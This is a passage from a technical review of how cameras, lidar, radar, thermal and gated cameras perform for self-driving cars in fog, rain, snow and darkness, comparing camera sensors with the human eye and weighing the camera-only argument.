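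A wiper is the best way to clear the glass in front of a camera behind the windscreen. At 45 double sweeps a minute, the blade passes the camera about every 0.7 seconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 20 m. The wiper does not clean the side and rear cameras, and a dry blade smears salt.

Heaters are better at preventing ice than removing it. Melting a 1 mm layer of ice over 50 square centimetres takes about 1,500 joules, so a 10-watt heater needs at least two and a half minutes. Heaters don't remove mud, and they dry salt onto the glass.

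*A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal, 2026) reviews other ways to keep rain off a camera lens. Water-repellent coatings and coatings that spread water into an even film help only partly in continuous rain, and sprays need frequent reapplication. An ultrasonic cleaner, which shakes drops off the lens, costs more than 100 euros and serves one camera. Film crews use heated housings that can cost several thousand euros each.

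Their own device blows air across the lens. A blower with a top air speed of 338 km/h feeds a tube that branches to several cameras, and a flat nozzle at each lens turns the flow into a curtain that breaks up drops. The parts cost less than 100 euros in total. The researchers tested it on one camera outside the vehicle in December rain, using YOLOv4-tiny, a small and fairly old detector, to find a pedestrian in view:

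| Condition | Frames in which the detector found the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Dry, clean lens | 100% |
| Rain, no air | 8.3% |
| Rain, with air | 41.6% |

With the air jet, the detector found the pedestrian in five times as many frames as without it, but still missed the pedestrian in 58% of frames. The recordings lasted only 100 seconds per condition, so the exact values may not hold elsewhere. But the jet clears only the lens and doesn't affect rain further away, so drops on the glass must have caused at least a third of the loss in detection. A larger detector might have reduced the remaining loss.

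### Lane markings under snow

When snow covers a lane marking, no light from the paint reaches the camera. A clean lens, a wider dynamic range or a longer exposure doesn't help, and any line added by restoration software would be a guess. Human drivers can't see the marking either, so they follow wheel tracks, kerbs, posts and the car in front. A camera system can learn to use the same cues, or it can look up the lane on a stored map if it can locate itself precisely enough.

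*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) is a collection of 4,006 real Swiss driving images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The researchers drove each route again in good conditions, and labellers used the clear pictures to decide where the road lay under the snow. Each image took an average of 3.3 hours to label. A network trained on the snowy images still identified pavements worse than in any other condition, with a score of 71 against 76 to 77 elsewhere. The researchers attribute this to snow making road and pavement look alike.

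### Measured losses by condition

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American driving collection, and tested them on ACDC. Average precision, with a half-overlapping box counting as a match, fell by 0 to 3% in fog, 16 to 24% in snow, 19 to 35% in rain and 50 to 63% at night. These are shares of each detector's score in clear weather. YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five in clear conditions, lost the following:

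| Object | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1% | 6% | 0% | 22% |
| People | 10% | 24% | 10% | 35% |
| Buses | 0% | 52% | 58% | 78% |
| Trucks | 0% | 21% | 38% | 91% |
| Average of the four | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |

The results for buses and trucks strongly affect the averages, but some of them are based on very few vehicles. The night images contain only 22 trucks and the foggy ones only 23 buses. The results for cars and people are more reliable, and they show that darkness hurts detectors trained on clear days much more than weather does.

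The tiny loss in fog may understate the harm, because the clear and foggy images come from different countries and cameras, and the Swiss scenes may have been easier. ACDC also doesn't record the visibility distance. Sakaridis and colleagues found a far larger gap when they tested HRNet, a network that assigns every pixel to a class such as road or person. Its score, the average overlap between predicted and true areas, was 80.4 on the clear German images used to train it and 38.4 on ACDC's fog. Some of that drop must also come from the change of camera and streets, since older networks lost less.

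Average precision combines results from every confidence threshold, but a car has to use one. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) measures how many false alarms a detector must accept to keep missed objects to 20%. For YOLOv8x on DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real photographs in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, the number was 1.6 to 6.2 per image. At night on BDD100K, it was 43 to 117. No car could brake for that many false alarms, although software that tracks objects over several frames would remove some. With a single threshold for all of DAWN's weather, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog, exceeding the 20% limit, so a car would need to adjust the threshold to the conditions.

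### What training on bad weather can fix

Real images of the right weather help a great deal. ACDC has only 400 training images for each condition, yet HRNet's scores roughly doubled or tripled when it learned from them:

| HRNet's training images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather only | 38.4 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 20.6 |
| ACDC, all four conditions | 74.7 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 65.3 |

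The trained network scores 3 to 6 points below its clear-weather score in fog, rain and snow, and 15 points below it at night. Training on both collections also slightly raised its clear-weather score, to 81.2. People remained difficult to identify in fog. DeepLabv3+, another network in the study, scored 53.5 for people after training on fog, compared with 67 to 78 after training on each of the other conditions. Distant people are small in the image, and fog reduces the contrast of distant objects most.

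Real fog is hard to collect and its density is beyond anyone's control, so many researchers add it by computer. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, simulated 666 driving scenes, each in clear air and at three visibility distances. They then trained the same detector, YOLOv8-m, in different ways to find vehicles up to 100 m away. It scored 69.2% in clear air. In fog, its average precision was:

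| Visibility distance | Trained on clear images | Clear training, best fog removal | Trained on that fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 56.1% | 62.7% | 69.3% |
| 100 m | 45.9% | 55.9% | 71.6% |
| 50 m | 27.2% | 43.8% | 64.7% |

Training the detector on foggy images recovered nearly all of the lost performance. At 100 m visibility, the detector even did better than in clear air. Panwar and colleagues attribute this to the fog hiding distracting backgrounds while every labelled vehicle remained within the visibility distance.

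Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, got a less encouraging result when they added fog to real photographs from Waymo's cars. Their detector, YOLOv12m, found 36% of the labelled objects within 100 m in clear air. With 25 m visibility it found 8%, or 23% after training on fog of that density. Training on slightly thinner fog raised this to 25%, perhaps because the thickest fog leaves too little in the image to learn from. The detector trained on the thickest fog found only 22% of objects in clear air, so a car that relied on such specialised networks would have to switch between them correctly.

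Both studies probably overstate how well the software performs in fog. The fog formula reduces a photograph's noise along with its contrast, and adds the veil without the shot noise that real fog would bring. It also assumes even lighting, so it leaves out the glow of headlamps, although half of the FogDrive scenes are set at night.

Results on real fog support this doubt. Synthetic fog is useful for controlled comparisons, but it is a poor substitute for real fog in training. On ACDC, a network trained with synthetic fog scored 45.6 in real fog, no better than RefineNet trained only on clear images, which scored 46.4. A network also trained on unlabelled images of real fog reached 51.2, and RefineNet trained on labelled ones reached 63.6. Taylor and colleagues cite an older experiment in which synthetic fog raised average precision for cars from 30.5% to 35.3%, but the test had only 33 real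 images.

*Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand that makes real droplets at a chosen visibility distance but is only 30 m long. Contrast loss depends on the ratio of an object's distance to the visibility distance, so an object 30 m away in 33 m visibility loses about as much contrast as one 90 m away in 100 m visibility. But the nearer object covers nine times as many pixels, so detection is easier in the chamber than on the road at the same contrast loss.

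### Cleaning up the image in software

Restoration software is meant to clear fog, rain or snow from a picture before it reaches the detector. In the FogDrive test, the best method recovered between a third and a half of the detection performance lost to fog. *PhysDNet* (2026) reports recovering a similar share on real driving frames with added fog, 55% against 43% for the best earlier method, though the fog had lowered that detector's score by only about 6 points.

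Making a foggy image look better doesn't necessarily help a detector. Panwar and colleagues fine-tuned a modern network that reproduced the clear image far more faithfully than the other methods, but it helped the detector no more than a simple formula from 2009 that needs no training. The formula produces unnatural pictures, but it boosts contrast and edges, which a detector can use. Neither method can restore a distant vehicle that the fog has erased from the image.

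The results for rain are mixed. *Global Modeling Matters* (2025) tested rain removal before detection on 2,496 real driving scenes. Its new method beat a much larger competing method by only 0.01 in average precision, and two of the other methods led to false and missed detections. *Unifying Physically-Informed Weather Priors in A Single Model for Image Restoration* (2026) is more encouraging. Its single network handles haze, rain and snow, and improves detection on real as well as synthetic images.

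Image restoration makes most sense for a detector that can't be retrained. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), which studied the detection of distant drones, also found that training on fog was more reliable than restoration, and that restoration was most useful for detectors that had never been trained on fog.

### Caution without knowing the danger

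Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, might compensate for poor visibility with general knowledge of driving. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such models on more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about real driving, much of it in fog, rain, sleet and snow. The models received lidar and radar images as well as camera images, so a camera-only system would have less information.

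| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a suitably cautious action | 92% | 99.8% |
| Identify where the risk lies | 53% | 68% |
| Judge whether a planned path is safe | 54% | 72% |

A model might score high on the first task by always picking the most careful answer, so a high score is weak evidence that the models understood the scene. It is also unclear whether weather lowered the other scores. On a related task, judging how visible an object was to each sensor, Gemini scored 56% in normal weather and 57% in fog, and GPT-5 did better in sleet than in normal weather. Newer models have since replaced both.

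Yan and colleagues also trained a smaller model. Training on normal-weather questions raised its score for judging paths from 52% to 98%, and training on bad-weather questions added only one more point, so most of the gain came from learning the task rather than from adapting to bad weather. Even then, it identified the source of the risk only 61% of the time. A car that slows down in fog without locating the danger is safer than one that doesn't slow down, but it may still brake too late for a pedestrian.

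## The human eye compared with a camera

Drivers cope with darkness, glare and fog without lidar, so the eye is an obvious standard for a car's cameras. Comparisons between the two are often wrong because the eye's dynamic range over time is very different from its dynamic range at a single moment.

Given time to adapt, a person can see both by starlight and in full sun. *A Perceptually Inspired Variational Framework for Color Enhancement* (2025) puts the total range of light levels at about 10 billion to one, or 200 dB. *Preliminary Result on the Direct Assessment of Perceptible Simultaneous Luminance Dynamic Range* (Jiang and Fairchild, 2021) mentions values of up to 14 log units (powers of ten), or 280 dB.

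Kunkel and Reinhard (2010), in *A reassessment of the simultaneous dynamic range of the human visual system*, measured the range of brightness the eye can see while it stays adapted to one background. They showed volunteers faint striped patterns on a noisy grey background, and made the patterns brighter and then darker until nobody could see them. The two limits were 3.7 log units apart, which is a ratio of about 5,000 to one, or 74 dB (20 × 3.7). A car sensor that records 120 dB in one exposure covers a ratio 200 times as large.

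The eye's dynamic range within a single view may be even lower than 74 dB. In *HDR in Consideration of the Abilities of the Human Visual System*, Lenzen, Hedtke and Christmann object that Kunkel and Reinhard measured the bright and dark limits one after the other. On a road, a headlamp and a dark coat can be in view together, and the lamp's light scatters inside the eye and makes the coat harder to see, as stray light does in a camera. When Jiang and Fairchild measured the range directly, they found a maximum of about 3.3 log units, or 66 dB.

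Lenzen and colleagues asked 41 people to make out black letters on dark grey patches between two bright bars on a television. The range of brightness people could see at once was widest when the bars were small, far from the patches and as bright as the screen allowed, about 1,000 cd/m². Brighter bars hid more of the dark patches but still increased the ratio between the brightest and darkest visible levels. Headlamps are much brighter than that screen, so drivers may see a wider range on the road than the study measured.

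| What the figure describes | Ratio | Decibels |
|---|---|---|
| Eye, given time to adapt | 10 billion to 1 or more | 200 to 280 |
| Eye at one moment, limits measured in turn | 5,000 to 1 | 74 |
| Eye at one moment, direct measurement | 2,000 to 1 | 66 |
| Eye beside bright bars, dim room | 616 to 1 up to 8,561 to 1 | 56 to 79 |
| Samsung car sensor, one exposure | 1 million to 1 | 120 |
| Same sensor, exposure varied from 0.1 to 33 ms | 300 million to 1 | 170 |

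The eye therefore has a wider total range than the sensor but a narrower range at any one moment. In the earlier tunnel example, the sunlit road outside has a luminance of 3,200 cd/m² and the pedestrian's coat 0.16 cd/m². The sensor records both, but if the road is near the top of a driver's 5,000-to-one range, the driver can't make out anything darker than about 0.64 cd/m², which is four times as bright as the coat.

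The sensor's advantage over the eye is smaller in a complete camera. The eye's figures include the effect of light scattered inside the eye, but the sensor's figure excludes light scattered by the lens and windscreen. If the lens and windscreen scatter one part in 10,000 of a bright area's light over a dark area, that scattered light is as bright as an object 80 dB dimmer than the bright area.

Laser Focus World's *Challenges of full autonomy for sensing in autonomous vehicles* (2022) compares car cameras of 120 dB or more with a "nominal 120 dB range" for the eye, spanning night and day vision. This makes the two look equal, although the camera captures its range in one frame and the eye covers its range only by adapting. The eye's figure may also follow another convention, in which every 10 dB is a factor of ten, and it would then be 240 dB on the scale used for sensors.

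Dynamic range is separate from speed of adjustment, although *Super Sensors*, by the driverless-car company Motional, credits the eye with an advantage in dynamic range because it adjusts faster than a camera at a tunnel entrance or exit. A 70 dB camera needs several frames to find a new exposure, while a 120 dB camera may not have to change its exposure at all.

### Seeing in the dark

The retina has two kinds of light receptor. Cones work in brighter light and distinguish colours, while rods work in dim light but don't distinguish colours. After strong light, cones recover within 5 to 10 minutes and rods take up to 40 minutes, according to *Dark Adaptometry as a Diagnostic Tool in Retinal Diseases*. *Shedding light on dark adaptation* reports that light strong enough to bleach over 90% of the rods' pigment reduces sensitivity about 100,000-fold. *Impaired Rod-Mediated Vision is the Functional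 Hallmark of Ageing* cites studies from the 1950s and 1960s that found recovery worsens with age.

Oncoming headlamps bleach far less pigment than that, so drivers usually recover from them in seconds. But a car at 30 m/s travels 90 m in three seconds. A camera can reset its exposure within a few frames.

Rods can respond to a single photon. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, found that people could report one photon reaching the eye slightly more often than chance. The title of *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* indicates that the primate retina gives up some of this sensitivity to record contrast more accurately. The detection threshold is still typically fewer than 10 photons within about 300 milliseconds, according to *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency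 of the human eye*.

This sensitivity rarely matters in headlamp light. The pedestrian in the low-light example, 100 m away with 3 lux on the coat, sends more than 100,000 photons into a driver's pupil in a tenth of a second. The difficulty for both the driver and the camera is telling the coat from its background.

The size of the opening matters more. A young adult's pupil widens to about 7 mm in the dark. The wide-angle camera in the low-light example, if its pixels are 2.1 micrometres wide, has an opening of about 2.1 mm, so the eye collects 11 times as much light from the same pedestrian. The eye also adds up light for longer, up to 110 milliseconds in cones and 210 in rods, compared with 11 to 33 in one camera frame. The sensor makes up part of this difference by registering a larger share of the photons that reach it, and software can combine frames to add up light over a longer time.

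Miller argues that cameras still can't match the eye in low light. That is probably true of small wide-angle cameras, but it isn't a physical limit. The narrow-view windscreen camera described earlier, with its 9 mm opening, collects about 1.7 times as much light as a 7 mm pupil in the same time.

### Sharpness, and where it points

Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, moved a display towards and away from 18 people to find the finest detail they could see. The limit averaged 94 pixels per degree at the centre of gaze, fell by a factor of 2.3 at 10 degrees off centre, and was about 22 pixels per degree at 20 degrees. A wide-angle camera with 32 pixels per degree is therefore about a third as sharp as the eye where the driver is looking, but sharper than the eye beyond roughly 15 degrees from that point.

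John Krafcik, a former chief executive of Waymo, thinks the resolution of Tesla's cameras is too low. In Electrek's *Waymo founder John Krafcik* (2026), he describes a car with seven 5-megapixel cameras, only one with a narrow view. He puts its effective vision at 20/60 or 20/70 and says the other cameras would fail a driving-licence eye test.

His estimate is reasonable for the wide-angle cameras. 20/20 vision corresponds to 60 pixels per degree, so 20/60 vision corresponds to 20 pixels per degree and 20/70 to about 17. A 5-megapixel sensor is roughly 2,700 pixels wide, which gives 18 to 23 pixels per degree across a view of 120 to 150 degrees. Most American states require 20/40 vision, or 30 pixels per degree, for a driving licence, though Maryland grants a restricted licence at 20/70, according to the Maryland Department of Transportation (2022).

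Camera resolution depends partly on what a carmaker is willing to install. Behind a lens with a 35-degree view, the same sensor would have 77 pixels per degree, better than 20/20 vision. But a fixed narrow camera can't turn towards a child on the pavement, as a driver's eye can. Covering 120 by 67 degrees at 60 pixels per degree would take about 29 million pixels, compared with 8 million in current car sensors.

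### Visors, glances and cameras all round

A driver can lower a visor to keep direct sunlight out of the eye, which prevents both saturation and stray light. A fixed camera would need a movable shade to do the same. Squinting and sunglasses also help the driver. Different parts of the retina adjust their sensitivity separately, so a bright sky affects the view of a shaded road less than it would in a camera with one exposure for the whole frame.

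Drivers can also see past dirt on the windscreen more easily than a camera can. A 3 mm speck of mud covers about a quarter of a degree when the eye is 70 cm behind the glass, and the driver can see what is behind it with the other eye or by moving their head slightly. The same speck blurs more than 3 degrees of the image when a camera is 5 cm behind the glass.

These advantages don't protect every driver from glare. The Maryland Department of Transportation presentation describes 1,801 drivers aged 65 to 84, of whom 120 crashed within two to four years. Sensitivity to glare significantly predicted who crashed.

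A car's cameras can cover every direction at once, while a driver who looks in a mirror for one second at 30 m/s travels 30 m without a clear view ahead. Cameras also don't get tired or drunk, and a computer can react faster than a person. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a common assumption for human drivers, a car at 20 m/s needs about 63 m to stop. If a computer reacts in 0.5 seconds, the car needs about 43 m, so the computer could detect a pedestrian 20 m later than a driver and still stop in time.

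### The argument from human driving

Elon Musk wrote in October 2021 that "Humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets", as Teslarati's *Tesla tells new FSD Beta members their cars will use Pure Vision* reports. He concluded that cameras and silicon neural nets are the "only way" to a general solution. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, had made the same case to investors in 2019, telling them that they had driven there without "shooting lasers out of your eyes". Written out in full, the argument is:

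1. People drive safely by sight alone.
2. Cameras match the eye.
3. Neural networks can match the brain.
4. Therefore, cameras are enough for a car to drive safely.

If people can drive by sight, at least one method without lidar works. Musk's "only way" goes further, because it rules out other methods that may also work. Karpathy also pointed out that signs and traffic lights are designed for eyes, which is a good reason to fit cameras, and Waymo fits 13 of them. Tesla's separate argument is that extra sensors can contradict the cameras.

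Miller rejects the claim that people drive by sight alone, because they also hear sirens and feel a loss of grip. But this does little to support lidar, because a car can have microphones, motion sensors and wheel-speed sensors without lidar or radar. Deaf people also drive. The claim in the first premise that people drive safely is more doubtful, especially at night.

### How people drive in the dark

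Traffic crashes killed 7,080 pedestrians in the United States in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026). The Governors Highway Safety Association's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026) reports that, where the lighting was known, 76.5% of the deaths happened after dark and 19.9% in daylight. The share after dark was 83% on interstate highways and 55% on local roads. The association projects 6,732 pedestrian deaths for 2025, a fall of about 5%.

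Between 2010 and 2020, pedestrian deaths rose by 63% in darkness and by 21% in daylight or other light, according to the National Academies' *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Night* (2025). Most people walk and drive mainly by day, so the risk per mile must be much higher at night. Nobody can calculate that risk exactly, because the United States has no good count of miles walked.

Drinking and late hours explain part of the difference, but the seasonal change in when pedestrians die suggests that darkness itself matters. In winter, 33% of pedestrian deaths happen between 6 and 9 p.m., when it is mostly dark. In summer, when much of that period is light, the share is at most 17%, and the peak moves to between 9 p.m. and midnight.

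A computer would avoid some of these crashes without seeing any better than a person, because it would not drive drunk or speed. NHTSA estimates that 15% of fatal pedestrian crashes in 2024 involved a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or higher, the legal limit in most states. Police linked speeding to 8.1% of pedestrian deaths. Preventing all of these crashes would reduce pedestrian deaths by at most about 23%. Constant attention might prevent many others. The Governors Highway Safety Association warns that official figures almost certainly underestimate distraction. For a larger reduction, a car would need to monitor the road more consistently, react faster or see better than people do.

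People are also safer drivers than the total number of deaths suggests. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, or roughly 490 million miles for each pedestrian death. An automated system would therefore have to make fatal errors very rarely to match the average driver, even though that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

### Do cameras match the eye, and networks the brain?

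How well a car's cameras compare with the human eye depends on which cameras it has. A good sensor can record a wider range of brightness at one moment than the eye can, and several cameras cover more directions. A narrow-view camera can also come close to the eye's sharpness in the direction it faces. But a wide-angle camera collects less light and shows less detail than the centre of the eye, and a driver can lower a visor to block the sun, which isn't possible with a fixed camera. In 2021 Musk claimed that vision, when it works, "works better than the best human". That is plausible for watching all directions at once, but less so for seeing a pedestrian who is wearing a dark coat at the edge of the headlight beam or is in line with a low sun.

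However, a camera doesn't have to match the eye in every respect. Regulators accept some drivers with poor eyesight, as Maryland does with its restricted licence, and a computer's faster reactions can make up for a shorter range of sight. This is the best reply to Krafcik's criticism, but it works only if the car limits its speed to suit what its cameras can see.

Whether networks can match the brain is a question about software. People can guess from a face or gesture what someone will do next, and Miller doubts that computers can do the same. He also says a network may fail on objects that rarely appear in its training data, such as a fallen tree or an unusually shaped lorry. He describes two fatal Florida crashes, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver assistance system hit white lorry trailers. He reports that federal investigators found the vision systems had failed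 to detect the trailers against a bright sky.

Those crashes are weak evidence against camera-only driving today. Tesla didn't start removing radar until 2021, so both cars probably had it and still crashed. Networks have also improved greatly since those crashes. No known physical limit prevents a network from interpreting the sensor's data as well as a person would.

### As good as a driver, or as safe as practicable?

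Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a camera-only car can drive about as safely as a person. Musk has said that cameras can make a car "dramatically safer than the average person". That is possible if many crashes come from inattention and slow reactions, but it doesn't follow from the fact that people drive by sight, because reliance on sight also explains some of the deaths at night.

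If a driver and a camera both miss a pedestrian in dark clothing beyond the low beams, the camera-only car has done as well as the driver. But if an affordable extra sensor would have detected the pedestrian in time, the car was not as safe as practicable. Miller prefers this second standard and argues that automated cars should perform as well as the technology allows.

What counts as practicable depends partly on cost. Miller reports that in 2019 a Waymo car might have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computing equipment, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to a car. He cites projections that a full set of sensors, including several lidars, might add only $2,000 to $3,000 by 2030. If so, leaving out a sensor that prevents deaths will become harder to justify, even in a car that already drives better than the average person.

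## Lidar, radar and infrared: what they add and where they fail

An extra sensor makes a car safer only if it detects things that the cameras miss. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) used a test car that carried all the main candidate sensors. The team drove it 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019, and produced the first large collection of bad-weather driving data from several kinds of sensor.

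| Sensor on the test car | What it measures directly | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Two colour cameras | Visible light from each direction | 1,920 × 1,024 pixels |
| Two lidars | Distance, and strength of the reflection | Range 100 m and 120 m |
| Radar | Distance, direction, and speed towards or away from the car | Range up to 200 m, angular resolution 1 degree |
| Thermal camera | Heat radiation from each direction | 640 × 480 pixels, noise below 0.1 °C |
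| Gated camera | Laser light reflected from a chosen band of distances | 1,280 × 720 pixels, 120 images a second |

### Lidar

Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness doesn't shorten its range. Sunlight can interfere because some of it has the same wavelength as the laser. A filter in front of the detector removes most other wavelengths. Timing helps distinguish the laser pulse from the remaining sunlight, because the pulse returns all at once while sunlight arrives at random times. *A 320x240 SPAD dToF Flash LiDAR sensor combining TDC and multi-time-gating* (2026) describes a lidar chip with single-photon pixels and a range of 108 m. The paper's images in full sun, at 100,000 to 130,000 lux, show objects only 20 to 30 m away. Reducing the resolution to 160 by 120 pixels made the image of the brightest scene less noisy.

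Fog is a much bigger problem. The light has to cross the fog twice, so the returning signal follows

lidar return ∝ reflectance × e^(−2bd) / d²

where b is the fog's extinction coefficient and d the distance. With 100 m visibility, 5% of the light survives the round trip to a pedestrian 50 m away, compared with 22% for a camera in daylight.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of range. A lidar that can just detect an object 100 m away in clear air would detect it at about 35 m in this fog, and at 24 m when visibility is 50 m. The second figure agrees well with measurements by Bijelic and colleagues, who found that lidar could detect objects no further than 25 m away in fog with less than 50 m visibility. A car at 54 km/h needs about 26 m to stop, which is slightly more than that range.

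Lidar partly makes up for the lost light by timing its returns, which lets it separate them by distance. A camera pixel adds up all the light that arrives during its exposure, including light scattered by fog anywhere along its line of sight. If a lidar pulse lasts 5 nanoseconds, the return from a coat 50 m away overlaps only with light from a slab of fog 75 cm thick. Under the headlamp example's scattering assumption, a coat that reflects 10% of the light sends back nearly 30 times as much as that slab. There, the fog sent the camera over ten times as much light as the coat did.

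However, the fog close to the car also returns a strong signal. By the same estimate, the slab 5 m ahead returns about 50 times as much light as the coat. This light arrives 300 nanoseconds earlier, so the lidar can distinguish the two signals if it keeps both, but most lidars report only the two or three strongest peaks for each beam and discard the rest. Some light also bounces between several droplets and arrives late, so it looks like a reflection from further away.

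Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how often this discards a real object. They released artificial fog between a prototype lidar and one to three parked cars, 10 to 20 m away, and stored the full signal in steps of 1 nanosecond, or 15 cm of distance. The true surface was among the three strongest peaks in 65.8% of the beams aimed at a car in moderate fog, where 40 to 70% of the usual reflection came back, and in 34.9% in the densest fog. Some of the missing cars may still be recoverable from the full signal, so part of lidar's weakness in fog comes from processing. A commercial lidar might also do better than the prototype.

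Raindrops and snowflakes can produce false lidar points in mid-air and weaken the reflections from objects behind them. Snow can also build up on the lidar's cover and completely block the view ahead. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) shows examples of this in heavy snow.

### Radar

Car radar sends radio waves at about 77 GHz, with a wavelength of 3.9 mm. A common type steadily raises the frequency of its signal and finds the distance to an object by comparing the echo's frequency with the one it is sending when the echo arrives. If the frequency rises by 1 GHz in 50 microseconds, an echo from 90 m away returns after 0.6 microseconds, and its frequency is 12 MHz lower than that of the outgoing signal. Movement also shifts the echo's frequency, by about 15 kHz for an object approaching at 30 m/s, so radar measures speed directly.

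Darkness and sunlight don't affect radar, and fog barely weakens it. A typical fog droplet is about 10 micrometres wide, which is several times the wavelength of lidar light but only a four-hundredth of the radar's. Droplets this small relative to the wavelength hardly scatter radio waves, although the water absorbs a little of their energy. In thick fog, a radar signal loses roughly a tenth of its power on the way to an object 100 m away and back. Raindrops are a few millimetres wide, close to the radar's wavelength, so in heavy rain of 25 mm an hour the signal loses about 40% of its power over the same path. Both losses are small compared with lidar's losses in fog. Wet snow on the radar's cover can impair it more than snow in the air.

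The long wavelength also makes the picture coarse. The smallest angle that a radar can resolve, in radians, is roughly

angular resolution = wavelength / antenna width

A radar antenna needs to be about 22 cm wide to resolve 1 degree, which is 1.7 m at 100 m. Two pedestrians walking side by side at that distance would appear as one. Matching the resolution of a wide-angle camera with 32 pixels per degree would take an antenna about 7 m wide. Radar also can't detect the colour of a traffic light or the paint on a road, and a person reflects much less of the signal than a car.

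Stationary objects are difficult for radar for a different reason. When the car drives at 30 m/s, a stopped lorry, a metal sign and a bridge straight ahead all approach at 30 m/s, so radar can't pick out the lorry by its speed as it could a moving vehicle. Traditional car radars also measure height poorly or not at all, so they can confuse a lorry under a bridge with the bridge. Braking for every stationary echo would cause constant false alarms, so makers often programmed their systems to ignore many such echoes, including some from real obstacles.

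Imaging radar, also called 4D radar, reduces this problem by measuring height as well as distance, direction and speed. It combines signals from many small transmitters and receivers to work like a larger antenna. A bridge 5 m above the radar and 100 m away appears nearly 3 degrees above the horizontal, so a radar that resolves 1 or 2 degrees vertically can separate it from the road. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) describes imaging radar as weather-resistant and cost-effective. However, imaging radar still produces far fewer points than lidar, and signals that bounce off walls or barriers can create ghost objects.

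### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records infrared radiation at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres. Oncoming headlamps emit little at those wavelengths, so they barely affect the camera. If a pedestrian's clothing is 5 °C warmer than the road, the difference is at least 50 times the noise of the thermal camera in the table. Neither dark clothing nor standing above the headlamp beam changes this.

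In a thermal camera's image, the contrast between a person and the surroundings shrinks when both are equally warm, as can happen with asphalt after a hot day. Wet clothing also hides some of the body's heat. Thermal radiation crosses fog only once, from the person to the camera, but its wavelength is close to the size of the droplets, so dense fog still weakens it considerably. Ordinary glass blocks this radiation, so the camera can't sit behind the windscreen, where a wiper could keep its view clear.

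A thermal camera should be useful for automatic braking at night. A car at 45 mph, the top speed in the American pedestrian test, needs about 44 m to stop. With 640 pixels across a 32-degree view, a person 1.7 m tall is about 44 pixels high at that distance, which should be enough for a detector. A thermal camera would probably also cope with the reflective strips that the Honda and Mazda couldn't handle in the insurers' test, because the strips' visible brightness has little to do with their temperature. None of the three cars in the test had a thermal camera, so this remains a prediction. Bijelic and colleagues recorded thermal images on their drives but reported no detection score for them.

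### Gated cameras

A gated camera combines a camera's resolution with some of lidar's ability to judge distance by timing light. It lights the scene with very short flashes of near-infrared laser light and opens its shutter after a chosen delay. To record only what lies between 50 and 100 m away, it opens the shutter 333 nanoseconds after the flash and closes it at 667 nanoseconds. Light reflected by fog in the first 50 m arrives before the shutter opens, so the camera doesn't record it.

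The fog weakens the light as much as it weakens lidar's, but scattered light obscures it less. Software can also calculate the distance to the object at each pixel by comparing images from overlapping distance bands. *Gated2Depth* (2019) used this method to produce a clear distance map in conditions where the lidar's map was full of clutter.

*Gated Stereo* (2023) combined two gated cameras and tested their distance estimates against lidar measurements up to 200 m. By day, the average error was about 2.2 m, which is 1.8 m (45%) lower than that of the best method using two ordinary cameras. *Cross-spectral Gated-RGB Stereo Depth Estimation* (2024) added ordinary cameras and reduced the error at night from 2.25 to 2.03 m. The combination also worked for small objects on the road by day and night, when ordinary cameras alone had too little light at night and gated cameras alone had too little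 resolution by day.

Cameras with near-infrared lamps are already standard for monitoring the driver inside the car. According to *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026), they are still mainly a research subject outside the car because they need their own light and don't capture colour. Eye safety limits the power of the flashes, which also have to compete with sunlight by day.

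### Detection in real bad weather

Bijelic and colleagues recorded 1.4 million frames and labelled about one in a hundred, including roughly 1,000 in dense fog, with visibility below 100 m, and 4,000 in snow or rain. They trained the same type of detector on each sensor's data, using only clear weather, and then on four sensors together. The table gives average precision for cars of moderate difficulty:

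| Sensors | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 75.8% | 78.5% | 78.3% | 74.4% |
| Gated camera | 62.0% | 69.6% | 66.8% | 61.3% |
| Lidar | 57.3% | 54.8% | 25.2% | 52.3% |
| Radar | 8.5% | 13.2% | 13.6% | 11.0% |
| All four, simple combination | 78.0% | 78.7% | 68.5% | 75.3% |
| All four, weighted by information | 85.6% | 88.0% | 81.5% | 83.7% |

The camera's score hardly changed in fog, while lidar's fell by more than half. Bijelic and colleagues point out that the foggy scenes were simpler, with fewer cars hiding one another, which also explains why radar improved. The camera's steady score therefore doesn't show that fog is harmless to cameras. The test also scored boxes drawn in the camera's picture, which suits cameras and puts a coarse radar at a large disadvantage.

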